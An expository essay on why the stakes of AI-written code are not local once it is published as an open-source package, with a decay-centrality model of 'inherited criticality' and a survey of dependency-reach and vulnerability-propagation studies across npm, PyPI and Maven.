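# Why criticality is not local when AI-written code enters shared open-source dependencies

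## How packages spread code, and the advice to review by stakes

Anyone may read, use, change and share the source code of open-source software. Developers build most new programs partly from it, installing ready-made packages that strangers have published and writing the rest themselves. AI systems now write a growing part of that code, and one rule of thumb for reviewing it is to let the AI write freely where a failure would do little harm and to read its work closely where a failure would do a lot. This is sensible for code that stays in the program it was written for, but published code can be reused elsewhere. When code written for a hobby ends up in software that a hospital or a bank runs, it is hard to say whose potential harm the author should have considered.

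### How a small library travels

Suppose a developer is making a kitchen timer for herself and needs a function that turns text such as "1h 30m" into a number of seconds. She writes it in forty lines of JavaScript and decides to share it. She gives the code a name and a version number, 1.0.0, and uploads it to npm, the registry for JavaScript. Her code is now a package, a unit of reusable code with a name and a version that other software can install. A registry is the public service from which developers install packages in one language (Python's is PyPI). The upload takes one command, and nobody at npm reads the code first.

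Some weeks later, the author of a calendar library finds her duration parser and adds it to his manifest, the file that lists the packages his code needs. The parser is now a direct dependency of the calendar library, and the calendar library is a dependent of the parser. Another team builds a tool that sends reminders and lists the calendar library in its manifest. That team never lists the parser and may never have heard of it, but the installation program fetches it anyway because the calendar library cannot run without it. The parser is therefore a transitive dependency of the reminder tool. When a software supplier then builds a hospital's scheduling program on the reminder tool, that program also includes the forty lines from the kitchen timer, three dependencies down and perhaps among hundreds of other packages.

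Suppose the parser deletes commas because its author thought of them as thousands separators, so it reads the European "1,5h" as fifteen hours. She types decimal points and never triggers the bug. The same forty lines fail for a nurse in Munich who enters "1,5h" to schedule a repeat check in an hour and a half.

Packages keep spreading new code after a project first adopts them. A manifest usually gives a version range instead of one exact version. Under semantic versioning, a maintainer raises the first number when a release may break dependents, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. The usual npm range, ^1.0.0, accepts every later release below 2.0.0. If the parser's author publishes 1.0.1, a fresh installation can pick it up without anyone downstream making a decision. Teams prevent unexpected changes with a lockfile, which records the exact version of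 every direct and transitive dependency so that each build uses the same code. Locked versions become outdated, so bots such as GitHub's Dependabot propose updates as new releases appear. Some teams accept these updates automatically when their tests pass, because a security fix can then reach running systems within hours, but a bad release can reach them just as fast.

As the parser gains users, some will want to change it. They send pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer can accept ("merge") or reject. A maintainer is someone with the right to merge changes or publish releases, and small packages often have only one. Dependents seldom read the source of what they install, so the maintainer may be the last person to read a change before it reaches the hospital.

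### Coding agents and vibe coding

In *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, Simon Willison defines an agent as a system that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A coding agent is one that can both write and execute code. *Agentic Programming*, an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes how a programmer types a request, often attaching saved guidelines. The model then creates and edits files, runs the program, checks the test results and continues, often for a long time, before people review its work.

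By late 2026 these agents can do most ordinary programming. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, writes that the first model that usually got his daily coding problems right arrived in November 2025. A year later, he writes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can build any software that he can imagine and clearly describe. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models now have even odds of completing tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Some teams already leave most of their changes to agents. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that an agent in the messaging service Slack lands 65% of the product-engineering pull requests for the Anthropic team behind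 the coding tool Claude Code.

People use these tools in different ways. In assisted coding, a developer asks for suggestions and works through them piece by piece. In what many now call agentic engineering, the agent writes nearly everything, and a person plans the work, reviews the result and answers for it. Vibe coding means accepting the code without reading it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), also on Fowler's site, limits the term to cases where the user never looks at the code, and complains that many people stretch it to cover agentic work in general. In a post on *Will the future of software development run on vibes?* (2025), Willison held that a developer who has reviewed, tested and understood all the code was not vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line. A package can therefore consist wholly of AI-written code and still have had a careful reader, and it is hard to tell from outside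 whether it has.

### The advice

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X, which *Vibe Coding* reproduces in full. He described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back to the model without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could readily follow. He called this approach "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

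That remark was about his own weekends, but others soon turned similar judgements into guidance. Willison told people to "go wild" on experiments and low-stakes projects. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Engineering* (2026) lists prototypes, hackathon demonstrations and personal scripts as proper uses, because the only user of a broken script can generate it again. *Vibe Coding* has the most careful wording, limiting the practice to disposable software used only by its author or a close group of collaborators who understand and accept the risks. On this account, wide use is itself a reason to look at the code.

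Erik Schluntz, a researcher at Anthropic, applied the idea to professional work in a May 2025 talk, transcribed in Sozai's *Vibe coding in prod*. ("Prod" is production, the live system that customers use.) He said that AI could then do tasks about an hour long, and that this length was doubling every seven months. Engineers could still read an hour's worth of output, but they would not keep up once a model produced a day's or a week's worth at a time. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months, which would mean engineers fall behind sooner than he expected.

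Schluntz's answer was to manage the AI as executives manage experts whose work they cannot check line by line. A chief technology officer, for example, writes acceptance tests for a specialist's system, and a chief executive spot-checks the accounts. But he noted that such checks do not reveal technical debt, the extra future work caused by code that is awkward to change. People can find it only by reading the code. He therefore advised confining vibe coding to "leaf nodes", the parts of a codebase on which nothing else depends, so that any problems stay there. He said engineers should still understand the trunk and branches in depth, because other things will be built on them.

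Schluntz supported this with an example from his team, which had merged a 22,000-line change, most of it written by Anthropic's model Claude, into the company's production code for reinforcement learning (training models by reward). People spent days on the requirements and on guiding the model. They designed stress tests for stability and gave the system inputs and outputs that a person could verify without reading everything in between. When asked about security, Schluntz said the system ran entirely offline, which made the team very confident that no security problem could arise. Much of the safety in his example therefore came from the setting, which the team knew and controlled.

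The argument for reviewing by stakes is strong. People have limited time to read code, and Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that an agent can write a thousand lines faster than he can read a paragraph. Anyone who wants people to read everything has to explain where the hours will come from. Some code will go unread, and somebody has to choose which. The expected harm from an unread line is roughly the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the damage it would do if it were. Better models lower the chance of error everywhere, but an error in a payment system can still do far more damage than one in a kitchen timer, so it makes sense to give review time first to the code that could do the most damage. A team can still review a prototype properly on the day it decides to rely on it.

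The chance of a later review depends on somebody noticing that the stakes have changed. Willison warned in March 2025 that there is often pressure to put a good enough prototype into production. Inside a company, people who do this can at least find out where the prototype came from. But the duration parser's author gets no message when the calendar library adopts her code. She can look up download counts and public dependents on npm, but the hospital's private program will not be among those dependents. The hospital's supplier also does not know that it has adopted her code.

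The same difficulty applies to leaf nodes. In a single codebase, an engineer can confirm that a function is a leaf by searching for calls to it and finding none. In a public registry, every package is a leaf on the day its author publishes it, but other people determine whether it stays one by choosing whether to depend on it.

The rule is also starting to loosen for high-stakes code. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, still thinks that vibe coding is fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people use. Yet he no longer reviews every line that agents write for him, even in production. If he asks for something routine, such as an endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results, he expects the code to be right, and so far it has been. He compares this to using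 an image-resizing service built by another team in a large company, where he would read the documentation and look at the source only if something broke. The comparison makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each time unreviewed code works, he becomes more likely to trust the model when he shouldn't. This is one very experienced developer's account of his own habits, with no count of errors, but it suggests that high-stakes code doesn't always get a full review.

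Willison's image-resizing service is in effect a dependency, and developers have always used dependencies without reading the source. In the past, they could assume that the author had at least read the code, because the author wrote it. With vibe-coded packages, it may be that nobody has read it, and the adopter can't easily find out. A long history of changes, a good introduction and thorough tests used to be signs of care, but Willison says he can now produce all three in half an hour. He looks instead for evidence that somebody has used the software for a while. That test is reasonable, but it covers only the uses that people have tried. The kitchen timer could have run daily for years without anyone typing a decimal comma.

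### Four routes out of the first project

Code can leave its intended setting in at least four ways, which differ in how much the writer could have known.

- Other developers adopt a new package. This is the story of the duration parser. At the time of writing there are no dependents to count, and most of those that come later will be strangers.
- A maintainer publishes a new release under a name that people already trust. Here the dependents exist before anyone writes the new line, and version ranges and update bots can carry it to them quickly. The stakes are easier to know in advance than with a new package, although a contributor who is fixing one small annoyance may not think to check.
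- Someone copies the code. A developer pastes the forty lines into another program, or takes over the whole project under a new name. The copy need not appear in any manifest, so the original author cannot see it, and if she later corrects the comma bug the correction will not reach it.
- The same model writes the same code in unrelated projects. If many developers ask one model for a duration parser, and the model tends to delete commas, the flaw will turn up in programs that have no package in common and no link to one another. Karpathy gave an example of the habit that opens this route in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*: he vibe coded a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units for a language model, where he would otherwise have had to adopt an existing library. Doing so spares a project one dependency. It also means that nobody can warn all the projects with the same fault by announcing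 a flaw in one named package.

To review by stakes, a developer has to judge how much her code will matter before she shares it, and she may not be able to. The developer of the kitchen timer could easily judge the stakes for the timer itself, but the stakes for the parser inside it depended on a calendar library, a reminder tool and a hospital that she had never heard of.

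## A formal account of inherited criticality

A small model can quantify the harm a bug in the duration parser would do to its author and to the hospital, and show when the difference should change the author's decision about review.

### Stakes on a graph

Picture all software as a directed graph. Each package or finished program is a node, and an arrow runs from a package to every piece of software that uses it directly, which is the way a fault travels. Each node u has local stakes s(u), the harm that a failure would do in that project alone. Let p be the chance that a failure passes one link, from a package to a direct dependent, and let d(u,v) be the number of links on the shortest route from v to u. The inherited criticality of a package v, the harm that its failure could do across all the software that relies on it, is then

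C(v) = Σ s(u) · p^d(u,v)

where u ranges over v itself and all its direct and transitive dependents. The package's own stakes count in full. The formula multiplies a direct dependent's stakes by p, those of a dependent two links away by p², and so on.

C(v) is a version of decay centrality, a measure from network economics, with stakes as weights and the package itself included. Jackson proposed decay centrality in 2008, and *Centrality Measures in Networks* (Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi, 2016) describes it. The measure takes a factor between 0 and 1, raises it to the power of the distance to each node that a given node can reach, and adds up the results. In C(v), that factor is p. When p is close to 1, C(v) approaches the total stakes of everything downstream. When p is close to 0, it is little more than the package's local stakes.

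A failure passes a link only if the dependent installs the faulty version, calls the faulty function, gives it an input that triggers the fault, and lacks any check that would catch the result. So p depends on the fault as well as on the package, and the same package can be critical for one kind of fault and harmless for another. If the duration parser vanished from npm, almost every fresh build that needed it would fail, but the comma bug affects only programs whose users type decimal commas.

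### A hobby library under a hospital

Suppose a hobby library, A, has stakes of 1, where stakes are arbitrary numbers in one common unit of harm. A game and a logging library, B, both use the hobby library. A web framework uses B, and a hospital system uses the framework.

| Software | Local stakes | Links from A | Adds to C(A) at p = 0.9 | Adds to C(A) at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby library A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
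| Game | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Logging library B | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Web framework | 5 | 2 | 4.05 | 0.05 |
| Hospital system | 1,000 | 3 | 729 | 1 |
| Total | | | 736.75 | 2.35 |

At p = 0.9, the library is about 737 times as critical as its author's own use would suggest, and nearly all of that comes from the hospital. At p = 0.1, the hospital adds only as much as A's own stakes. Only p differs between the two cases, so the argument that hobby code can be critical depends on how much failures weaken as they pass through the dependency chain. An error in estimating p has a larger effect over a longer chain. Over three links, p = 0.9 preserves 73% of the hospital's stakes, p = 0.5 preserves 12.5%, and p = 0.1 preserves 0.1%.

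### How published models treat the weakening

The closest precursor of C(v) is in *An Ecological Approach to Software Supply Chain Risk Management* (2016). Benthall, Pinney and colleagues gave each PyPI package an exposure equal to its own downloads plus the exposure of its dependents, and multiplied this by a measure of how fragile the package and its dependencies were. In effect they set p to 1, so exposure did not weaken as it passed from dependents to the package. They acknowledged exceptions, such as a developer who repairs an inherited flaw in her own application and never sends the fix upstream.

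*Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) also uses full transmission. It multiplies the change in a package's maintenance score by the number of packages that rely on it, counting the package itself. It weights all packages equally because nobody had validated any other weights, although this would give the hospital system the same weight as the game. On this measure, 730 of the 718,750 packages studied account for about 80% of the effect of better maintenance, so most packages have little effect on others.

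Other models do let effects fade. *No Free Lunch For Programmers* (Boysel, 2023) treats a project's quality as partly the quality of its dependencies. A shock to one project reaches its direct dependents multiplied by a factor β, their dependents multiplied by β², and so on. The arithmetic is the same as for p^d, but the powers of β give the size of a harm that always arrives, whereas p^d in C(v) is the probability that the full harm arrives.

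*Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2022) describes a model of the Rust language's packages in which each dependency matters less when a library has more of them. The model multiplies the share of a library's contributors who are still active by the share of its dependencies that still work, and the library's chance of failing is one minus the square root of that product. A library with half its contributors active and two-thirds of its dependencies working has a 42% chance of failing. If everyone stays and one of two dependencies fails, the chance is 29%, but if one of ten fails it is only 5%. This dilution makes sense for the gradual loss of maintenance that Schueller and Wachs study, but less sense for the comma bug, because nine sound packages will not correct a tenth that reads "1,5h" as fifteen hours.

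The rule for when a node fails can matter as much as the shape of the network. *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* (Niu, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) compares a strict rule, under which a node fails if it loses any input, with more tolerant ones. In its synthetic networks, letting nodes survive until half their inputs had failed cut the average loss to between 6% and 9% of the loss under the strict rule. Installing software is close to the strict case, since a manifest lists packages that the program needs. A running program may have ways around a fault, such as a second data source or a nurse who notices an odd time. None of these models measures how often an ordinary bug gets through, so p could still be 0.9 or 0.1.

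### Several routes, and the highest stakes

The formula for C(v) assumes that only one path connects any two nodes, but real dependency graphs have many parallel paths. Suppose the hospital system also uses a second web framework built on B, so that a fault in A can reach it through either framework. If each link passes failures independently with p = 0.9, the chance that the fault reaches the hospital rises from 0.729 to about 0.868. The formula still gives 0.729, because the shortest distance has not changed. Adding the probabilities of the two routes would give 1.458, which is impossible for a probability.

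Benthall and colleagues warned that their calculation counts a dependent once for every path to it, which can greatly inflate the count. In Bioconductor, a collection of packages for biological research, Niu and colleagues found a link that lies on 221,031 paths but leads to only 342 of the end packages whose failure they were counting.

A more faithful version would use the independent cascade model, which David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos introduced to study how influence spreads. Each newly affected node gets one chance to affect each of its neighbours, and the aim is to find the expected number of nodes affected. According to *Sketch-based Influence Maximization and Computation* (2014), computing this number exactly is #P-hard even for a single starting node, meaning that no efficient exact method is known or expected. Researchers instead simulate many random cascades and average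 the results. The shortcut is acceptable here because any error in C(v) is an underestimate. With independent links, extra routes can only raise the chance of arrival.

A simpler alternative is to give each package the highest stakes found among itself and its dependents. This avoids the problem of multiple paths and needs no estimate of p. But it ignores distance, so A, B and the web framework all score 1,000 because a hospital is somewhere downstream of each. A team with time to review only one of them can't use these scores to choose. The sum does rank them, at about 737 for A, 817 for B and 905 for the framework when p = 0.9. The maximum also ignores the number of dependents, so a thousand more games using A would add 900 to its sum but leave its maximum unchanged. The maximum is a reasonable measure of the worst case, but deciding what to review requires something closer to the sum.

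### Who gains from a review

Suppose that a careful review of A takes effort worth 5 units and lowers its chance of failure by 0.01. The author's own stakes are 1, so the review reduces her expected loss by only 0.01 and isn't worth doing for her alone. At p = 0.9, it reduces everyone's combined expected loss by 0.01 × 737, or about 7.4, which justifies the effort. At p = 0.1, the combined reduction is only about 0.02, which is too small. The review breaks even when A's inherited criticality is 500, which happens when p is about 0.79.

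More generally, a review is collectively worthwhile when C(v) exceeds the review's cost divided by the reduction in risk. The author's own calculation uses s(v) instead of C(v), so the two calculations lead to different decisions only when that threshold lies between s(v) and C(v). If an AI reviewer could achieve the same reduction for 0.02 units, the threshold would fall from 500 to 2, and reviewing A would be collectively worthwhile even at p = 0.1, though still not for the author alone.

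Economists call this an externality, an effect of a decision on people who had no part in making it. A's author would bear the whole burden of the review, while other people would receive more than 99% of the benefit. She can perfectly follow the advice to review by stakes and still skip a review that society would want.

Network security has a large literature on the same problem. In the model of *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), each participant who invests in protection makes the whole network safer, and the resulting level of investment is always inefficient, though not necessarily too low. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) credits Daron Acemoglu and colleagues with showing that people can overinvest as well as underinvest. A well-defended target, for example, may divert an attacker to someone else. Accidental bugs are not diverted in this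 way, so underinvestment is the more natural worry for them.

There is evidence that software vulnerabilities harm firms other than the supplier. *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (Ottonello and Rizzo, 2024) found that customers of companies with vulnerable software were more likely to suffer cyberattacks, and that their investment and sales growth declined. Those suppliers risked losing paying customers, which developers of free packages often don't have. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) argues that free availability further weakens the incentive to pay for security, even though critical infrastructure runs on the code.

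Adopters create externalities too, because each new dependency exposes the software downstream of the adopter. *Vulnerability Webs* (Fritz, Georg and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,897 dependencies among 16,102 Python repositories and found that this externality was negative. A related study of Rust, *A Strategic Model of Software Dependency Networks*, found a positive externality for other coders. Sharing code spreads faults but also saves work, and C(v) counts only the faults.

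In principle, those who benefit from a review could pay for it. At p = 0.9, the hospital alone gains 7.29 from a review that costs 5, so its supplier should be willing to fund one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which companies that depend on open source pay for finding flaws and give maintainers validated fixes instead of raw reports. But a supplier can fund a review of A only if it knows that A matters to it, and when many suppliers depend on A, each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

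### What the author cannot see

Better incentives would not be enough, because authors can't look up private dependents such as the hospital's system. An author who cared about the hospital as much as about herself, and who looked up every public dependent before deciding, would find only the game, the logging library and the web framework. At p = 0.9, these give A a criticality of 7.75, about 1% of the true figure. She would conclude that the review would save 0.08 units and skip it.

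Partial information about dependents can be misleading. Niu and colleagues simulated networks in which an observer sees only some of the final outcomes and traces their dependencies backwards. On average, observing about 7% of the outcomes was enough to find 90% of the packages at the origin of the chains, but reliably ranking the links by how much flowed through them required observing almost 88% of the outcomes. So if a few hospitals published lists of their software's components, researchers could discover many of the packages underneath but still be badly wrong about which ones mattered most.

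The problem is harder because the author writes A before it has any dependents, when C(A) is 1. Her decision depends on the criticality A could have later, weighted by the chance that it gets there. Niu and colleagues point out that predicting beyond the observed network requires a model of how it grows. Suppose one hobby library in a thousand becomes as critical as A did. A new library's expected criticality is then about 1.7, far below the threshold of 500. For the review to be worth 5 units on the first day, the author would have to put the probability that the hospital adopts A at no less than about 68%.

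This supports the advice to review by stakes. Reading every weekend project as though a hospital might use it would waste a lot of time, and it is usually better to wait until a package gains important dependents. Somebody still has to notice when that happens. The case for waiting also does not apply to a new release of a package that already has many dependents, because the release's inherited criticality is high from the start.

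Unrelated projects can get the same flaw from the same AI model, a connection that the graph does not contain. Suppose a thousand projects each use the same model to write a duration parser, and each has a 1% chance of getting the comma bug. If the mistakes are independent, about ten projects will have it. If the model produces the same code for every project, there is a 99% chance that none has the bug and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases. Real models fall somewhere between the two because their answers vary.

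Since C(v) is an average, it would not distinguish simultaneous failures from separate ones, but simultaneous failures can be worse. A hospital whose scheduling system breaks down can send patients to another hospital unless that hospital's system has broken down too. A Carnegie Endowment paper on cyber risk uses "systemic" for the possibility that a single event sets off failures across many organisations. When projects share a bug, each review is also more widely useful, since a developer who finds the bug in one project learns something about all the others.

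A serious counterargument comes from Fritz and colleagues, who modelled vulnerabilities as an epidemic spreading through Python packages. They found that AI-assisted coding reduces systemic risk because developers can replace dependencies with code of their own. In terms of C(v), every removed link cuts off a route by which a fault could spread. But removing links doesn't stop a model from introducing the same mistake into many projects directly, so whether the benefit holds overall depends on how often models repeat their mistakes.

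### When a local judgement is sound

If nothing depends on an author's code and nothing will, the sum has only one term, her own stakes. A script that stays on her laptop meets this condition, as does a leaf node in a codebase whose engineers control what gets built on it. The condition is hard to guarantee once the code is published. Benthall and colleagues found that just over half of the PyPI packages they examined had no recorded dependency link in either direction, but their method missed some dependencies, and private programs would not have appeared in their data. An author who wants to be sure can keep the package off the registry. The npm publish command will not upload a package whose manifest marks it as private.

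Isolation has the same effect if it is enforced. When technical barriers stop every failure at the project's edge, p is zero on the outgoing links. A note asking people not to use the code in production does not enforce isolation, and a single barrier does not stop every fault. A sandbox that denies the duration parser access to files and the network will prevent it from stealing passwords, but the parser can still wrongly return fifteen hours. To contain that error, the scheduling program would have to check the result, for instance by asking the nurse to confirm the parsed time.

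The remaining possibility is that whoever adopts the code reviews it afresh, to a standard set by their own stakes. In the example, suppose the hospital's supplier reviews everything it ships, including transitive dependencies, and catches nine in ten of the faults that would otherwise reach the hospital system. C(A) falls from about 737 to about 81. A review by A's author would then save everyone a total of 0.8 units at a cost of 5, so her decision to skip it would be right for the hospital as well as for her.

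The advice to review by stakes depends most on this condition, which takes a lot of work to meet. If ten suppliers each spend 5 units reviewing A, they spend 50 on work that its author could have done once for 5. With hundreds of packages to consider, adopters look for ways to choose among them. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a study of how Rust developers pick dependencies to review, recommends a badge for contributors with a good standing in the community. Such a badge would help direct attention, but a trusted contributor can still submit AI-written code that she has not read. The adopter's review must also cover updates, because a supplier that reads version 1.0.0 line by line and then lets a bot install 1.0.1 is running changes it has never reviewed.

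## Measurements of how far one package reaches

Nobody can calculate C(v) for a real package, because no registry records how much harm its failure would do in each program that uses it. Registries publish every package's dependencies, so researchers can count dependents instead. A package's reach is the number or share of packages that depend on it, directly or transitively. Reach is an imperfect measure of inherited criticality because dependents have different stakes and some failures don't pass every link (p < 1). A package with a large reach can therefore be much less critical than its reach suggests.

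### From registry data to a graph

A researcher can build a dependency graph without installing or running any code. She downloads the metadata for each release in a registry, which includes its name, version number, date and manifest. She then makes a node for each package name and draws a link wherever one package's manifest lists another. To find the reach of the duration parser, she collects the packages that list it, then the packages that list those, and continues until no new names appear. She would find the calendar library and the reminder tool, so the parser has a reach of 2. Reach doesn't count private programs like the hospital's, so it leaves out most of the finished programs where a failure would do harm.

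A package's measured reach also depends on which dependencies the researcher counts. Manifests usually separate the packages a program needs to run from development dependencies, such as test tools, which only people working on the program install. Most studies of reach leave out development dependencies.

A link between two package names also ignores versions. If only version 1.0.1 of the parser has the comma bug, a dependent that requires 1.0.0 is safe, but a graph of names shows it as exposed. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 packages on PyPI and identified 4,655 that explicitly require a known vulnerable version of another package. Another 141,044 allow such a version, but someone who installs one of those today may well receive a later, repaired release. A researcher could report that 1% of the packages are exposed by counting only the first group, or 38% by counting both. Some studies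 avoid the problem by resolving the dependencies, or working out the exact versions that an installation would fetch. Google's deps.dev service publishes graphs of resolved dependencies.

### Packages and maintainers on npm

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) built a graph of the whole npm registry from the metadata of 5,386,239 releases of 676,539 packages, up to April 2018. They also recorded which accounts could publish each package. Besides reach, they measured implicit trust, their term for how many other packages a person takes on by installing one, and how many maintainers can publish at least one of those packages.

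Installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Between 2011 and 2018, the average package's direct dependencies rose only from 1.3 to 2.8, while its transitive dependencies grew quickly to about 80.

Reach was very uneven. The five packages with the most dependents each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry, but only about 20% of packages had any dependents. An average describes such a distribution poorly. The study reports an average reach of about 230 packages and an average of about 80 trusted packages. Within one graph, these averages must be equal, because each pair of a dependent and its dependency adds one to both totals, so the two figures probably cover different sets of packages.

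Reach was also uneven among maintainers. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half the registry. Zimmermann and colleagues considered what would happen if npm trained and vetted the most influential ones, checking their identities and securing their accounts. In their simulation, vetting about 140 of some 199,000 maintainers halved the average number of unvetted maintainers that a user had to trust, and vetting about 600 brought it below five. Having reviewers approve the code of the 1,500 packages with the most dependents would similarly have cut the average number of unvetted packages tenfold.

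A few hundred people or a few thousand packages account for most of the exposure, which gives some reason to hope that review can keep up with a registry of this size. Tsakpinis and colleagues' 2026 results on maintenance show that this concentration has lasted.

However, the simulation drops a vetted maintainer or package from the count, as though vetting removed all risk. A maintainer with a verified identity and a well-protected account can still publish the comma bug. Vetting the code addresses such bugs more directly, but it must be repeated for every release. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would change more than 100,000 lines in total, or about 250 per package.

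Individual packages reach much further now than in 2018. *Hidden Amplifiers* (Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray, 2026) reports current deps.dev counts for 50 packages on npm and PyPI. The npm package inherits, which has 23 lines of code, had 1,187,337 dependents, and utils-merge, which has eight lines, had 227,359. The package ms, which has five functions and converts text such as "2 days" into milliseconds, had 829,914. In 2017, its parsing function turned out to have a vulnerability that could let an attacker tie up a program with specially written text. No scanner had marked ms as risky beforehand, because it had no record of vulnerabilities and its code was very simple. Podder and colleagues chose their 50 packages from those with the most dependents, so the counts show how far a tiny package can reach but not how many tiny packages reach that far.

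### Java, and a comparison of ten ecosystems

The pattern also appears in Java. In *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*, Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman (2025) studied a sample of Java's main registry as a network of 1,397,519 nodes and 20,934,596 links. They built the sample from the 5,000 libraries that other software listed most often, plus everything within two steps of them. The full dataset, from August 2024, has about 15 million nodes and 134 million links. A node can be a library or a single release of one, so these totals can't be compared with Zimmermann and colleagues' count of package names.

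In the sample, 99.81% of the nodes formed one connected piece. Faults could spread less widely than this suggests, because the figure ignores the direction of the links. Two programs that share a library count as connected even though a fault in one can't reach the other. The sample was also likely to be connected because it was built outwards from 5,000 popular libraries. The list of hubs is more informative. Several were testing tools, such as JUnit and Hamcrest, which developers run while working on a program and normally leave out of the finished product. An ordinary bug in JUnit could cause a hospital supplier's tests to miss other bugs, but JUnit itself would seldom be running in the hospital.

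npm has a reputation as the worst registry for sprawling dependencies, because its developers favour small packages that each do one thing. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, tested this by taking 50 popular projects from each of ten ecosystems and resolving their full dependency trees with the standard tools. For each project, Arafat divided the number of transitive dependencies by the number of direct ones and called the result amplification.

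| Ecosystem | Mean direct dependencies | Mean transitive dependencies | Mean total | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 24.70 | 4.00 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 83.7 | 4.32 | 0.96 |
| Go Modules | 7.7 | 27.3 | 34.9 | 4.48 | 1.67 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

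By this measure Maven is nearly six times worse than npm. But the average Maven project and the average npm project have almost the same total number of dependencies, and the largest tree in the study, with 785 packages, was on npm. npm's amplification is low partly because its projects list so many direct dependencies. Arafat included development dependencies in that count for npm, while the Maven trees held only the packages needed to compile and run a project. The averages are also imprecise because they cover only 50 projects each. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11.8 to 40.9 for Maven and from 1.5 to 8.5 for npm. The results are a good reason not to assume that npm is the worst, but they don't establish that Maven is. The smaller totals for Python and Rust are probably more useful, since they suggest that a language's projects don't need trees of 80 packages.

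### Following known vulnerabilities

Researchers can also study reach by tracing known vulnerabilities. Public databases give each one an identifier called a CVE number, and researchers can look for the affected versions in other packages' dependency trees.

In *Decoding Dependency Risks*, Nachuma, Hossan and colleagues (2025) checked the dependencies of the latest releases of 635,003 Java packages in the same August 2024 dataset for known vulnerabilities. They found one among the direct dependencies of 31.39% of packages and among the transitive dependencies of 62.89%, while 35.04% had neither. To save computing time, they followed chains for no more than three levels. This probably missed few affected packages, since stopping at two levels would have given 60.20%. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) used a different sample from that dataset, 4,095,768 releases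 of any age. About 1% had a vulnerability of their own, while 46.8% had one only through their dependencies. The estimates differ by 16 points, but by either one, a Java package is far more likely to inherit a known flaw than to contain one.

To examine how far a single flaw travels, *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) drew 1.5 million package names at random from a September 2023 snapshot of npm. About 400,000 had disappeared or were deprecated or malicious, which left 1,077,946 packages. The study resolved each package's dependencies through deps.dev and looked up the exact versions in vulnerability databases. Of these packages, 21.60% had at least one known vulnerability in their dependency trees.

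One vulnerability, CVE-2023-44270, turned up in 24,882 packages, about 2.3% of the sample. The sample covered 38% of the names in the registry, so if it was representative, the same flaw was in the dependencies of roughly 65,000 npm packages. Twenty-three vulnerabilities accounted for half of all the instances that Robinson and colleagues found.

The actual risk in those 24,882 cases is much less clear. The flaw is in PostCSS, a tool for processing style sheets, and it matters mainly when a program checks style sheets written by strangers. A developer who runs PostCSS only on her own style sheets has the faulty version installed but faces very little risk from it. The affected packages had 812 dependencies on average and probably didn't use all of them. Robinson and colleagues accept that their method may overstate exposure when the vulnerable code is present but never runs.

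### Whether dependents call the faulty function

That concession is the main objection to every count of reach given so far. A package may contain hundreds of functions, and a dependent may use only two of them. If the fault is in a function the dependent never calls, the dependent should be unaffected.

Researchers measure how far a package reaches with a call graph, whose nodes are functions and whose links are calls from one function to another. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, applied this method to about 3 million releases of some 200,000 Java projects, all published between September 2021 and September 2022. They ran the analysis for each vulnerability and each release.

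1. Read the security report to find out which versions of the faulty package it covers.
2. Find the code change that repaired the flaw, and mark the functions that it altered as vulnerable.
3. Download the dependent release together with all its direct and transitive dependencies.
4. Build one call graph for the whole collection, including calls that cross from one package into another.
5. Start from the dependent's own functions and follow the calls. If any path arrives at a marked function, count the dependent as affected.

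Suppose the duration parser has one function that reads durations and another that prints them, and the fix for the comma bug changes only the reading function. If the calendar library uses the parser just for printing, no chain of calls leads from the calendar library, the reminder tool or the hospital's program to the bug. A call graph would therefore exclude all three, although a count of packages would include them.

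Source code alone doesn't always determine which function a call will run. In Java, related classes may each have their own version of a method, and which one runs can depend on what happens while the program is running. Mir and colleagues therefore linked each such call to every version it might reach. They also allowed paths to begin at any non-private method. Both choices make the analysis more likely to report a path that doesn't matter than to miss one that does.

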